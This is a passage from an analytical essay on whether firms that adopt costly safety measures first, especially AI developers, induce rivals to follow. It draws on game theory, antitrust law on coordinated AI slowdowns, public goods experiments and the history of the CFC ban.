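Much of the cost of a new safety test goes into working out which failures to look for, what equipment to use and how long to run the test. If A publishes its methods, or B hires A's engineers, B does not have to repeat all that work.

In the prisoner's dilemma, once A has adopted, B gets 3 by adopting and 5 by holding out. If A's experience makes the measure 3 cheaper for B, adopting brings B 6, so B adopts too, even in a single round and without any threat or promise. A then gets 3, instead of the 1 it would get if neither firm adopted. If the saving is less than 2, B holds out and A gets 0. Brandt and Nannerup mention that economists had already proposed this as one reason for early emission cuts, which might encourage new technology and give other countries policies to adapt.

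However, a firm gains more by adopting second. Suppose a measure is worth 8 to any firm that adopts it, and costs the first adopter 7 and the second 4. Either firm would gain 1 by going first and 4 by going second, so both may wait, in which case nobody learns anything.

Heal and Kunreuther list investment in knowledge as another case where tipping cannot occur, because the more research others do, the less reason a firm has to do its own. This is a serious objection if A hopes that B will share the cost of research, but less so if A only wants B to use the results, since B can adopt the measure without doing the research. To address underinvestment by countries, Harstad proposes tighter emission limits, so that each country needs clean technology for its own use.

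A also has to give up an advantage to publish its tests. If they make its product more reliable than B's, keeping them secret may win customers, while publishing them helps B catch up. Some costs also do not fall with experience. A better test may be cheaper to run but still take six months. If B is holding out to sign up customers who will not wait, A's published methods give it little reason to change course. Learning is most likely to persuade rivals to follow when most of the cost is engineering and very little of it comes from lost time.

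### A firm that has paid wants a law

A law can oblige B to adopt a measure it would never have matched. A's first move can make such a law more likely, both by giving legislators an example and by giving A more to gain from the law. If neither firm in the prisoner's dilemma has adopted the measure, a law binding both raises each firm's payoff from 1 to 3, so both should want it. Once A has adopted alone, A has 0 and B has 5, so the law would raise A's payoff by 3 and lower B's by 2. Moving first has therefore turned B from a supporter of the law into an opponent, just as an early move before a negotiation can lead B to refuse a deal it would otherwise have signed. A then needs legislators who care about more than the two firms' profits.

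Critics will say A is lobbying for its own benefit, and they will often be right. A could profit even from a law that did nothing for the public. If A has already bought its equipment, the law costs it little more, while its rivals still have to pay for theirs, and a small newcomer may be unable to. A may also want the law to require its own method when a cheaper one would be just as safe.

But A's motive does not determine whether the law is good. In Kunreuther and Heal's two-airline example, an airline that screens alone has expected costs of 295, and the other airline has expected costs of 100. A rule that makes both screen lowers expected costs to 95 each. The airline that was already screening gains 200, so it has an obvious interest in lobbying for the rule, but the other airline gains 5 and passengers benefit too. Kunreuther and Heal argue that insurance and liability will not necessarily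 lead both airlines to screen, and that it may take regulation, taxes or an industry association.

The details of a proposed law give a better idea of whom it serves. A law that sets a safety level and lets each firm choose how to meet it favors A less than one that copies A's procedures. A law that would make A spend more too is hard to explain as a way of burdening B. The timing of A's request also matters, because if A asked for the law before spending anything on safety, it was asking for a rule that would cost it as much as it cost its rivals.

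## The case for moving only when rivals are bound to move too

Instead of adopting a safety measure alone or waiting for its rivals, a firm can make a conditional commitment, a promise to adopt the measure only if named rivals do too. If A makes such a promise in the prisoner's dilemma, B can no longer get 5 by holding out while A adopts. B gets 3 if it adopts and 1 if it refuses. On this view, a firm that adopts unconditionally gives up the only thing it could have offered in exchange for its rival's adoption.

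### Offers that depend on what the rival does

Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, studied offers of the form "I will do one more unit for each of yours". Such an offer can stop the offsetting in the earlier example, where B cut back from 3 units of safety effort to 2.67 after A moved to 4 alone. Suppose A promises instead to supply exactly as much as B does. Each unit from B then adds two units to the total, so it is worth 2(12 − *Q*) to B instead of 12 − *Q*. B stops where this equals the cost of its next unit:

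2(12 − 2*q*₂) = 2*q*₂, which gives *q*₂ = 4.

Both firms supply 4 units and get 48 each, as if they had decided together, and B does so out of self-interest. But once B has supplied its 4 units, A's best reply is to supply only 2.67, which would give A 50.7 and leave B with 41.8. B will therefore accept A's offer only if it trusts A to deliver.

A deal requiring equal amounts of safety suits firms with equal costs but can fail when costs differ. Suppose B's effort costs twice as much as A's. Without a deal, A gets 36.7 and B gets 42.6. If they must supply equal amounts, B can get at most 36, so it refuses. But both gain if each agrees to keep adding safety until its next unit would cost 8.5. A then supplies 4.25 units and B about 2.1, and their payoffs rise to 38.1 and 47.1.

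Cramton, MacKay, Ockenfels and Stoft (2017), in *Global Carbon Pricing*, propose that every country commit to the same minimum carbon price, provided the others do. A country that argued for a higher price would then be asking every country to do more, whereas raising a separate pledge commits only the country that makes it. Safety testing has no obvious counterpart to a price per tonne of carbon, so firms would first have to agree on what counts as an equal effort.

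A promise can also take effect only once enough others have joined. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrial countries that had produced 55 percent of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. In Kunreuther and Heal's example of ten airlines, an airline gains from screening luggage only if at least seven others do it. Eight airlines could sign a pledge that starts when the eighth one signs. None would risk screening alone, and once the pledge started, each would get protection worth 95.6 at a cost of 95. The last two airlines would then gain by joining.

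The pledge works because no airline wants to be left out. But if firms can get the benefit without paying, each would rather stay out and let the others reach the threshold.

### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Scott Barrett modeled how many of *N* identical countries sharing an environmental resource would stay in a coalition that any member could leave. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization published an account of the model. In the simplest units, each unit of pollution that any country abates is worth 1 to every country, and abating *q* units costs a country *q*²/2.

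An outsider abates 1 unit, because anything more would cost it more than it gains. The *k* members of the coalition decide together and count the benefit to all of them, so each abates *k* units. If one member leaves, it cuts its own abatement from *k* to 1 and saves (*k*² − 1)/2. But the remaining members now have one country fewer to consider and abate *k* − 1 units each. Altogether, abatement falls by 2(*k* − 1), and the country that left loses that much benefit. It prefers to stay, or is indifferent, when

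(*k*² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(*k* − 1), that is, when *k*² − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 0.

The left side of the last expression equals (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3), so the condition fails for any coalition of more than three countries. A country leaving a three-member coalition would save 4 and lose 4, while one leaving a four-member coalition would save 7.5 and lose only 6.

The FAO's figures for ten countries, in larger units, show how little a coalition of three achieves:

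| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A group of three members secures about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation. If all ten joined, any one of them could raise its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving.

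A participation threshold holds members in a treaty only if they have some way of stopping themselves from lowering it later. If the treaty lapses unless all ten countries belong, a country that leaves gets 3,800 instead of 32,600, so no country will leave if it expects the threshold to be enforced. But the other nine would get 16,600 each by carrying on without it, and only 3,800 each by letting the treaty lapse, so a country that expects them to carry on will leave.

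The limit of three depends on the formula. The FAO lists other formulas under which the stable coalition ranges from no countries to all of them. When there are many countries, however, a large coalition forms only where cooperation would add little. In *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) also found small stable coalitions and examined how payments between countries might enlarge them.

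The result may be less discouraging for firms than for countries, since three members could make up a whole industry. But the model leaves out competition for customers. A third member is indifferent between staying and leaving, so it would leave if doing so won it any business from the other two.

### A cost for staying outside

A penalty on outsiders can hold a larger coalition together. In the simplest units, the penalty must be at least (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2 to keep *k* members from leaving. The minimum is 1.5 for a coalition of four and 31.5 for a coalition of ten, where it equals 63 percent of what each member gets.

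If each member imposes its own penalty, for instance by taxing the outsider's goods, the total penalty grows with the size of the coalition. Suppose each penalty lowers an outsider's payoff by *t*. A country that leaves a coalition of *k* then faces *k* − 1 penalties, and the largest stable coalition has 3 + 2*t* members. A penalty of 3.5 from each member is enough to keep all ten countries in.

Nordhaus (2015) proposed such an arrangement in *Climate Clubs*. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into making them. In his model of the world economy, coalitions without penalties achieved almost nothing, but a small tariff could sustain a large coalition with deep emissions cuts. A small tariff can be enough because it applies to everything a country sells to the club, while a moderate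 carbon price raises only some of the country's costs. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, also restricted trade with non-members.

Members must also be willing to impose the penalty. If it hurts them, the outsider may doubt that they will apply it, just as Olson's small firms need not believe the large firm's threat to do less. But a country that buys a large share of the outsider's exports may gain from a small tariff, because the outsider's sellers have to lower their prices.

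Firms cannot levy tariffs, but their large customers could refuse to buy untested products, and insurers could charge more to cover those products. But competitors that jointly refuse to deal with a rival may break competition law.

### How conditional promises fail

A conditional promise needs a condition that both sides can check. Some conditions are easy to check but are poor measures of the danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train an AI system, and asks when its members should raise the cap. If they raised it after a fixed period, everyone could tell when the period had ended, but that would not show that AI had become safer. A panel of experts could judge the danger itself, but governments might dispute its verdict.

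Two firms can also keep their promises forever without either adopting a safety measure, if each has promised to adopt it once the other has. They can avoid this by setting a common start date, or by giving their signed commitments to a third party that releases them together. A firm that does not want the measure at all can appear willing by making its promise depend on a rival that it knows will refuse.

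The condition can undo the measures once they are in place. Suppose five firms each promise to keep a measure for as long as the other four do, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of dropping it for reasons of its own, such as a cash shortage or a new chief executive. The chance that all five still have the measure is 77 percent after one year and only 28 percent after five. If the firms had ignored one another, nearly four of the five, on average, would still have it after five years. A false report that one firm has lapsed can do as much damage as a real lapse. AI companies that have written retreat clauses into their safety policies run a similar risk.

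This comparison assumes that the clause does not change each firm's 5 percent chance of dropping the measure. A firm may be less likely to drop the measure if it knows that the others will follow, and may have agreed to the measure only because of the clause. The five could also allow retreat only after two firms have lapsed, which would raise the chance that the arrangement survives its first year to about 98 percent. But each firm would then be tempted to be the one whose lapse the others tolerate.

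A notice period gives other members time to respond before one leaves. Finke recommends four months for his treaty, so that members would have time to react if an outsider began to catch up. That is about as long as the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken. Some arms treaties also require a departing state to name the extraordinary events behind its decision. Disputes still arise, and the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

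### What competition law allows

As the FAO points out, no court can force a country to accept a punishment for breaking a treaty, but firms can sign contracts that national courts enforce. In the prisoner's dilemma, if a contract fined a firm more than 2 for not adopting the safety measure, the firm would do better to adopt it whatever the other firm did. The FAO adds that many countries outlaw cartel agreements between firms, and a contract to develop or release products more slowly may look like one.

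In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that under the "per se rule", courts ordinarily condemn, without examining their effects, agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Under the "rule of reason", which applies to most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead applies these rules to four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which AI developers pause work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

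| Why the firms pause | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, without an agreement | Little |
| They have a contract with one another | Considerable, because it resembles an agreement to restrict output |
| Each has a contract with the same auditor and must pause if any firm's model fails | Still a concern, but an independent auditor and objective tests strengthen the case for the rule of reason |
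| A law requires it | None |

American antitrust law is therefore strictest about the arrangement that advocates of conditional promises most want to use. A firm may slow down alone, and its rivals may copy it, since courts have held that companies do not violate Section 1 merely by following one another. But if firm A slows down because firm B has promised to do the same, they have made an agreement, which Section 1 may prohibit.

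Firms have more legal freedom to cooperate on testing than on the pace of development. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects joint research from the per se rule. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover AI companies that design safety tests together but might not cover an agreed pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. He suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also describes the existing protection as partial. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the 2014 official statement that allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks is a useful model for sharing information about AI threats, but it does not settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or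 the pace of development.

Even an agreement on standards can be illegal if it sets a ceiling. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A shared minimum that each firm remains free to exceed avoids that problem. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the AI companies had left themselves little room by talking about a slowdown, when they could have presented joint safety protocols as the aim and slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, views such agreements more favorably, arguing that preventing a catastrophe increases output and promotes competition.

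These questions became pressing on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow down and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies reached an illegal agreement largely through their leaders' public replies to Amodei. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The claim is unproven, but it shows that if a company makes a conditional offer in public and a rival accepts, plaintiffs may cite the exchange as evidence of an agreement.

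American officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies seek both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 statement and that no AI company had yet asked to meet him, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, Koenig (2026) was reporting in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption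 that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff is much narrower. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The bill would help firms learn about a danger but would not let them agree on how fast to develop AI.

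Competitors have had no general guidance on cooperation since December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000. The newsletter aicentral notes in *The "Safety" Cartel* that the agencies began an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026. In November, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but saw value in official guidance. One of them warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that price competition would endanger the public.

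Guidance would also leave firms exposed to private lawsuits like the one from September. A company can ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a proposed agreement, but customers can still sue even if the answer is favorable. Only legislation could reliably protect firms that make an agreement on speed. Felstead also doubts that most safety cooperation is illegal, so competition law is a weak excuse for not sharing test methods. It is a more serious obstacle for a firm that will slow down only if its rivals promise to do the same.

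### Where the three positions part

The calculations behind these positions can't settle which one to adopt, because the choice also depends on facts about the industry. The most obvious is how rivals usually respond when one firm adopts a costly safety measure first. If they usually adopt it too, a firm that insists on a signed agreement delays the measure unnecessarily. But if they usually take advantage of the firm that moved first, a firm that tries to lead by example will spend a lot only to discover this.

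People also disagree about how much of the first mover's effort its rivals undo. A safety measure can be worthwhile for the public even if no rival matches it, as long as rivals reduce their own safety efforts by less than the first mover adds and not too many customers switch to a more dangerous product.

Conditional promises and reciprocity both depend on whether firms can verify restraint in time. If B secretly resumes development and A finds out only after B has a decisive lead, A's threat to abandon its own restraint is worthless. The case for waiting also depends on how much the first mover would lose. A firm that would lose a few months' sales can go first and see who follows, but one that would permanently lose its place among the leading developers has good reason to want its rivals bound beforehand.

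## Do people follow a costly example? Laboratory experiments

Outside a laboratory, nobody can observe what a rival would have done without the first mover's example. Researchers can estimate the effect of an example by randomly assigning people to groups that play a game with or without a first mover. A consistent difference in what the groups pay then comes from the example. The usual test is a public goods game, in which each player decides how much of her own money to put into a fund that benefits the whole group.

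### One player goes first

Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, gave each of four players 20 tokens per round. Every token in the common fund pays 0.4 to each of the four, whoever put it there. A player who contributes *g* tokens therefore earns

20 − *g* + 0.4 × (the total contributed by all four).

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, but the group as a whole receives 1.6. Each of the four players earns 20 if they all keep everything and 32 if they all contribute everything. If one player contributes all her tokens while the others keep theirs, she earns 8 and they earn 28 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma with more players and more choices. Each token adds the same amount to the players' earnings regardless of how much the others contribute, so unlike the countries in Hoel's model, players have no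 selfish reason to contribute less when others contribute more.

In the variant with a first mover, called the leader, one player contributes before the others, who see the amount and then choose at the same time. The payoffs don't change, so a selfish follower still contributes nothing. But suppose each follower adds a fraction *r* of a token for every token the leader contributes. The leader then gets back 0.4(1 + 3*r*) per token, so she breaks even if *r* is 1/2 and gains if it is higher.

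*Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled individual decisions from 14 experiments of this kind, all with randomly chosen leaders. Eleven of the experiments also had groups without a leader, which allowed a comparison across 369 groups. Groups with a leader contributed 50.7 percent of their tokens on average, and groups without one contributed 37.9 percent. Adjusting for differences between the experiments reduces the gap to 11 percentage points. Leaders contributed 59.6 percent and their followers 47.8 percent, so even the followers gave more than people in leaderless groups.

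Applied to the four-player game, these averages give the following results:

| | Tokens contributed | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Each player in a group without a leader | 7.6 | 24.5 |
| Leader | 11.9 | 24.3 |
| Each follower | 9.6 | 26.7 |

The leader earns about as much as she would in a group without a leader, and her followers get the whole gain. Experimenters call it the "leader's curse" that she earns less than her followers.

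When a leader contributed 10 percentage points more, her followers contributed about 7 points more. That is above the 5 points she needs to break even in the four-player game, but it probably overstates her influence. A leader whose group cooperated in earlier rounds is likely to contribute more, and her followers might have contributed more even without her example.

The effect lasted for the 10 to 20 rounds that the experiments ran. Contributions usually fall during a public goods game, and they fell more slowly in groups with a leader. However, the slower decline depends on a single experiment. When Eisenkopf and Kölpin excluded it, groups with a leader still contributed more, but the difference in the rate of decline was no longer statistically significant.

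Results also vary widely between experiments. In one, having a leader raised contributions from 24 to 50 percent. In another, by Gürerk and colleagues, groups with a leader contributed 49 percent and groups without one contributed 56 percent. Angelova, Güth and Kocher, in *Leadership in a Public Goods Experiment with Permanent and Temporary Members*, also found that leadership lowered contributions in groups with both kinds of members. Like a temporary member, a firm that expects to leave the market soon has little reason to build cooperation with its rivals.

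### What the follower knows

Hermalin proposed that people follow a leader because they learn something new from her effort. Potters and colleagues tested this by having 192 students play their two-player game for 18 rounds, changing partners after each round. A player earned 40 pence for each unit she kept, while each unit she contributed earned both players 0, 30 or 60 pence. At 30 pence, the prisoner's dilemma case, contributing a unit cost the player a net 10 pence.

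In some sessions, only the leader knew which of the three amounts applied. Total contributions there were about 50 percent higher when the follower could see the leader's choice. When the amount was 30 pence, leaders contributed 75 percent of the time if the follower could see their choice and 15 percent of the time if the follower could not. Followers copied a contribution 81 percent of the time and a refusal 92 percent of the time.

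In other sessions, both players knew the amount, and letting the follower see the leader's choice made no significant difference to the total. At 30 pence, followers copied a contribution only a third of the time, which is exactly the rate at which a leader breaks even. They never contributed after the leader had refused. Leaders contributed in only 27 percent of these rounds, so followers contributed in just 9 percent, compared with 27 percent when they could not see the leader's choice. Some followers would have contributed on the chance that the leader had too, but kept their money once they saw that she had not. Making first moves visible can therefore lower contributions if most leaders hold back.

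The players in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pooled experiments generally had no such gap in knowledge, yet leaders raised contributions on average. One likely reason is that the groups stayed together, so a follower who kept her tokens had to face the same people in the next round. Competing firms resemble these groups more than they resemble strangers who meet for one round. But leaders don't always help even when groups stay together. In Gächter and Renner's ten-round experiment, fixed groups with a leader contributed an average of 9.6 tokens per player, no more than the 10.2 in groups without one.

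### Followers watch each other

Gächter and Renner also asked their 96 participants in every round what they expected others to contribute, and paid them for accurate answers. Followers contributed nearly as much as they expected the other followers to, and the leader influenced them largely by changing that expectation. After the first round, the expectation depended more on what the other followers had contributed in the previous round than on what the leader contributed in the current one. An extra token from the other followers raised it by 0.52 tokens, compared with 0.37 for an extra token from the leader.

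These estimates imply that an extra token from the leader raised each follower's contribution in the same round by about a third of a token. She needs half a token more from each follower to break even, so she could profit only if her example also raised contributions in later rounds. Over the ten rounds, leaders cut their own contributions, and cooperation declined much as it did in groups without a leader.

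The opening round mattered most. Groups that started with low contributions tended to stay low, and a leader who gave little at first could hardly undo the effect by giving more later. A firm that adopts a weak safety measure, planning to strengthen it once rivals have joined, may run into the same problem. In an industry with three or more firms, firm B's response may also depend less on what firm A has done than on what B expects firm C to do. A would then gain more from securing one early follower than from making its own measure stricter.

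### Punishing a first mover who gives too little

In the experiments described so far, a contribution was worth the same however much others had given. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* tested Varian's model, in which one player's contribution makes another's less valuable. Each of two players had 17 tokens, and one of them valued the public good more than the other. If their valuations were fairly close and the player who valued it more went first, the model predicted that she would contribute nothing and the other would contribute 6 tokens.

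She contributed 7.7 on average, and the other player contributed 2.5. The total of 10.2 was below the 14.3 that pairs reached when they chose at the same time, as Varian had predicted, but he had expected the other player to contribute most of it. Followers were often unwilling to make up for a first mover who had given little. In the three treatments where this was possible, they contributed less than their own best reply in 30 percent of games, and did so more often as they gained experience. Most of these cases followed a first contribution of 0, 1 or 2 tokens.

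Followers lost money by refusing to make up the difference. In one treatment, a follower who also contributed zero after the first mover contributed zero, instead of the 15 tokens that would have earned her the most, lost 300 points and reduced the first mover's earnings by 705. Such refusals reduced the first mover's gain from contributing nothing. In theory, a first mover who valued the good more would have earned 17 percent more by contributing nothing than by supplying the good herself, but given how followers behaved in the laboratory, she would have earned only about 3 percent more.

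The same data are encouraging for a generous first mover, because followers in the laboratory offset its contribution much less than Varian's model implies. In the model, followers cut their own contributions by a full token for each one the first mover adds. The estimated cut was 0.43 tokens in one treatment, and smaller and not clearly different from zero in the two others.

A leader may also be able to punish followers. Güth and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, found that a leader raised contributions most when she could also exclude a member from the group. The 11-point gain in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's analysis comes from leaders who could only set an example. A firm could gain a similar power to exclude rivals if it controlled something they needed, such as a shared testing facility, though using that power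 might break competition law.

### A race between two invented companies

Public goods games leave out competition. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied it in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which pairs of people recruited online played rival companies developing a technology. Their main analysis used data from 338 of the 471 people they recruited.

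In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5. The choices also paid points straight away:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but could then lose everything in a setback. If the winner had played unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent. The chance was proportional to the share of unsafe rounds, so a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced a risk of 5, 30 or 45 percent.

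Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, to predict how often they played unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was about equally common at both risk levels.

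They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to copy their rival's previous choice. In the main analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe were at least 80 percent higher if the rival had done so in the round before. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout, which would make the players look as if they were copying each other. When a second analysis allowed for such differences, the estimated increase in the odds fell to about a third and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

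The evidence for the result in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This estimate was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048, against the usual threshold of 0.05) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). But players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival were estimated to be slightly more likely to play unsafe again the further ahead they were.

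The rules also gave a player who was behind a reason to take risks. Only a winner, or a player who tied for first place, could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose had nothing to lose by playing unsafe. A trailing company that rushes out a dangerous product has no such protection. Safe play also didn't make the rival any safer, so the experiment cannot show whether people free-ride on a competitor's caution. It gives better evidence about whether a rival's unsafe choice makes a company more reckless.

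In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same game, along with versions for three to five players. They found no strategy common to all the models. Models that played unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to a rival's last move or to falling behind. Adding players did not make unsafe play steadily more or less common.

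Pham and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the game, and found that a model could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Changing the labels for the two choices, or supplying correct arithmetic, could change how a model played even though the rules stayed the same. A model's choices may therefore reflect the wording of the task as much as any view about safety, so these results are weak evidence of how a company would act. The human results have other problems, but the wording of the labels is unlikely to explain why people copied their rivals.

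### From students to company boards

The stakes in these experiments were small, so returning a favour cost participants little. Potters and colleagues paid an average of £11.52 for a session of less than an hour, and Gächter and Renner paid €6 for half an hour. A firm that matches a rival's six-month delay may give up a large part of a year's sales. If people reciprocate less when it costs them more, the laboratory results overstate how often firms would match.

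Evidence from charities suggests that people also follow examples outside the laboratory. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* cites a field experiment by List and Lucking-Reiley in which raising the amount already donated from 10 to 67 percent of a campaign's goal increased later donations nearly sixfold. But donors do not compete with one another for customers, and neither do players in a public goods game. Followers who contribute less than their leader earn more than she does, but they cannot use their extra earnings to drive her out of the game.

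The small groups in these experiments fit an industry with a few large firms better. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates imply that a leader raises contributions by about 17 percentage points in groups of three, 11 in groups of four and almost nothing in groups of six. The last figure is uncertain because only two of the experiments with leaderless comparison groups used groups of six. Still, the pattern fits Olson's view that people respond more to one another in small groups.

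Anonymity probably makes people in the laboratory less cooperative. Participants did not know whom they were playing with and could not talk, whereas firms know their rivals, and customers and journalists can name a firm that refuses to follow. But firms also remember old disputes, so they may suspect a rival's motives when strangers would have no reason to. Experimenters choose leaders at random, while a firm chooses to go first, and its rivals may conclude that it did so because the measure cost it less than it would cost them.

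A firm's directors are also spending other people's money. A student who contributes because someone else did gives up her own earnings, but directors who match a competitor's safety measure have to justify the cost to shareholders, who are unlikely to be persuaded by fairness towards that competitor. The directors could more easily defend matching A's delay by arguing that A may have found a flaw that their own product shares. Potters and colleagues observed this kind of following when only the leader knew what a contribution was worth. Copying did not always benefit the follower, though. When a contribution was worth 30 pence, the follower's contribution brought the leader 30 pence and left the follower 10 pence worse off. A leader gained nothing from being copied only when contributions were worth nothing, whereas a competitor may gain from a matching delay even if there is no flaw.

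## How much do rivals undo, and what makes them follow? Environmental measures

Governments have often adopted costly environmental rules before their trading partners did, with far more at stake than the payments students receive in laboratory experiments. These first movers weren't chosen at random, so it is harder to tell what effect their example had. But the records cover decades, and in three cases (chemicals that destroy ozone, oil tankers and carbon emissions) they include the rivals' responses and the first mover's losses.

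### Ozone: a ban on spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere. Spray cans then accounted for about half of all CFC use.

In 1975, Johnson Wax, an American maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large consumer-goods companies followed (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). Customers were already turning away from the cans, so each company had its own reason to switch. Three federal agencies then banned CFC propellants in spray cans in March 1978, though the cans could still contain CFCs as solvents or active ingredients (EPA, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other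 Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*, 1993).

The ban cost the companies that filled the cans very little. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, describes it as essentially free, because pump sprays and other cheap alternatives already existed. The companies that made the CFCs lost much more. DuPont, the world's largest producer, lost a third of its CFC business, according to Smith (1998). Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers together lost about 20 percent of the world market.

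Much of the fall in the American share probably came from American customers buying less, rather than from foreign rivals taking sales. CFCs were expensive to ship, so most producers sold close to home. Suppose a country's producers make 50 of the world's 100 units and lose 20 when customers at home stop buying. They now make 30 of 80, so their share has fallen from 50 to 37.5 percent, although no foreign company has sold anything more.

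The European Community did far less. Germany called for a Community-wide ban but did not get one. In a common position from December 1978, reproduced by the European Commission (1979), the member states favored reducing CFC use as a precaution and expressed confidence that other countries would act too. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980) then required a 30 percent cut from 1976 levels in the use of the two main CFCs in spray cans by the end of 1981. It also barred producers from adding capacity, which costs an industry nothing until its existing plants are full. Producers such as Britain's ICI kept selling CFCs for spray cans.

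A few other countries went as far as the United States. By April 1980, Sweden and Norway had banned CFC propellants and Canada was about to, according to EPA's *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*. It is hard to count these bans as responses to the American one, because the governments had read the same science and the alternatives were just as cheap in their countries.

By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than offset the fall in CFC use caused by the American ban. The ban did not cover these uses, so total use could recover without rivals offsetting the cut. The ban may have slightly encouraged the growth, since it left plants idle and this kept CFC prices down.

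In 1980 the EPA proposed restricting the other uses. DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against the plan, and urged that any further controls be international. It had already lost business because of one national rule and wanted its foreign competitors bound before it accepted another.

### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont had looked for CFC substitutes in the 1970s, spending $3 million to $4 million a year by Smith's account, and then stopped. Manufacturers expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs were legal.

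In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists began to model continued growth in CFC production and concluded that it would do serious damage. That September, the company announced support for a worldwide limit.

DuPont attributed the change to the science. Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to money and to the threat of strict American rules. CFCs had become a poor business, with too many plants and low margins, and by then the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price. Few rivals could manage the sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars needed to make them. The final customer would barely notice the higher price, because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFC, a tenfold price increase adds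 $18.

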